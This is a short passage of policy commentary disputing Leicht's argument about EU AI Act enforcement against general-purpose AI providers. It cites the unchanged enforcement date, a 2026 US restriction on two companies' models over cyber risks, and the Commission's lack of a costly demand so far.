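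Part of Leicht's argument is also out of date. He cites repeated delays to the AI Act, but the start date for enforcement against GPAI providers did not change. In 2026 the American government restricted two companies' models because of what the models could do to computer systems, so it would be harder for Washington to dismiss a European demand about the same danger as protectionism. Leicht's central prediction is about a demand that would cost a leading developer a great deal of money, and the Commission has not yet made one.
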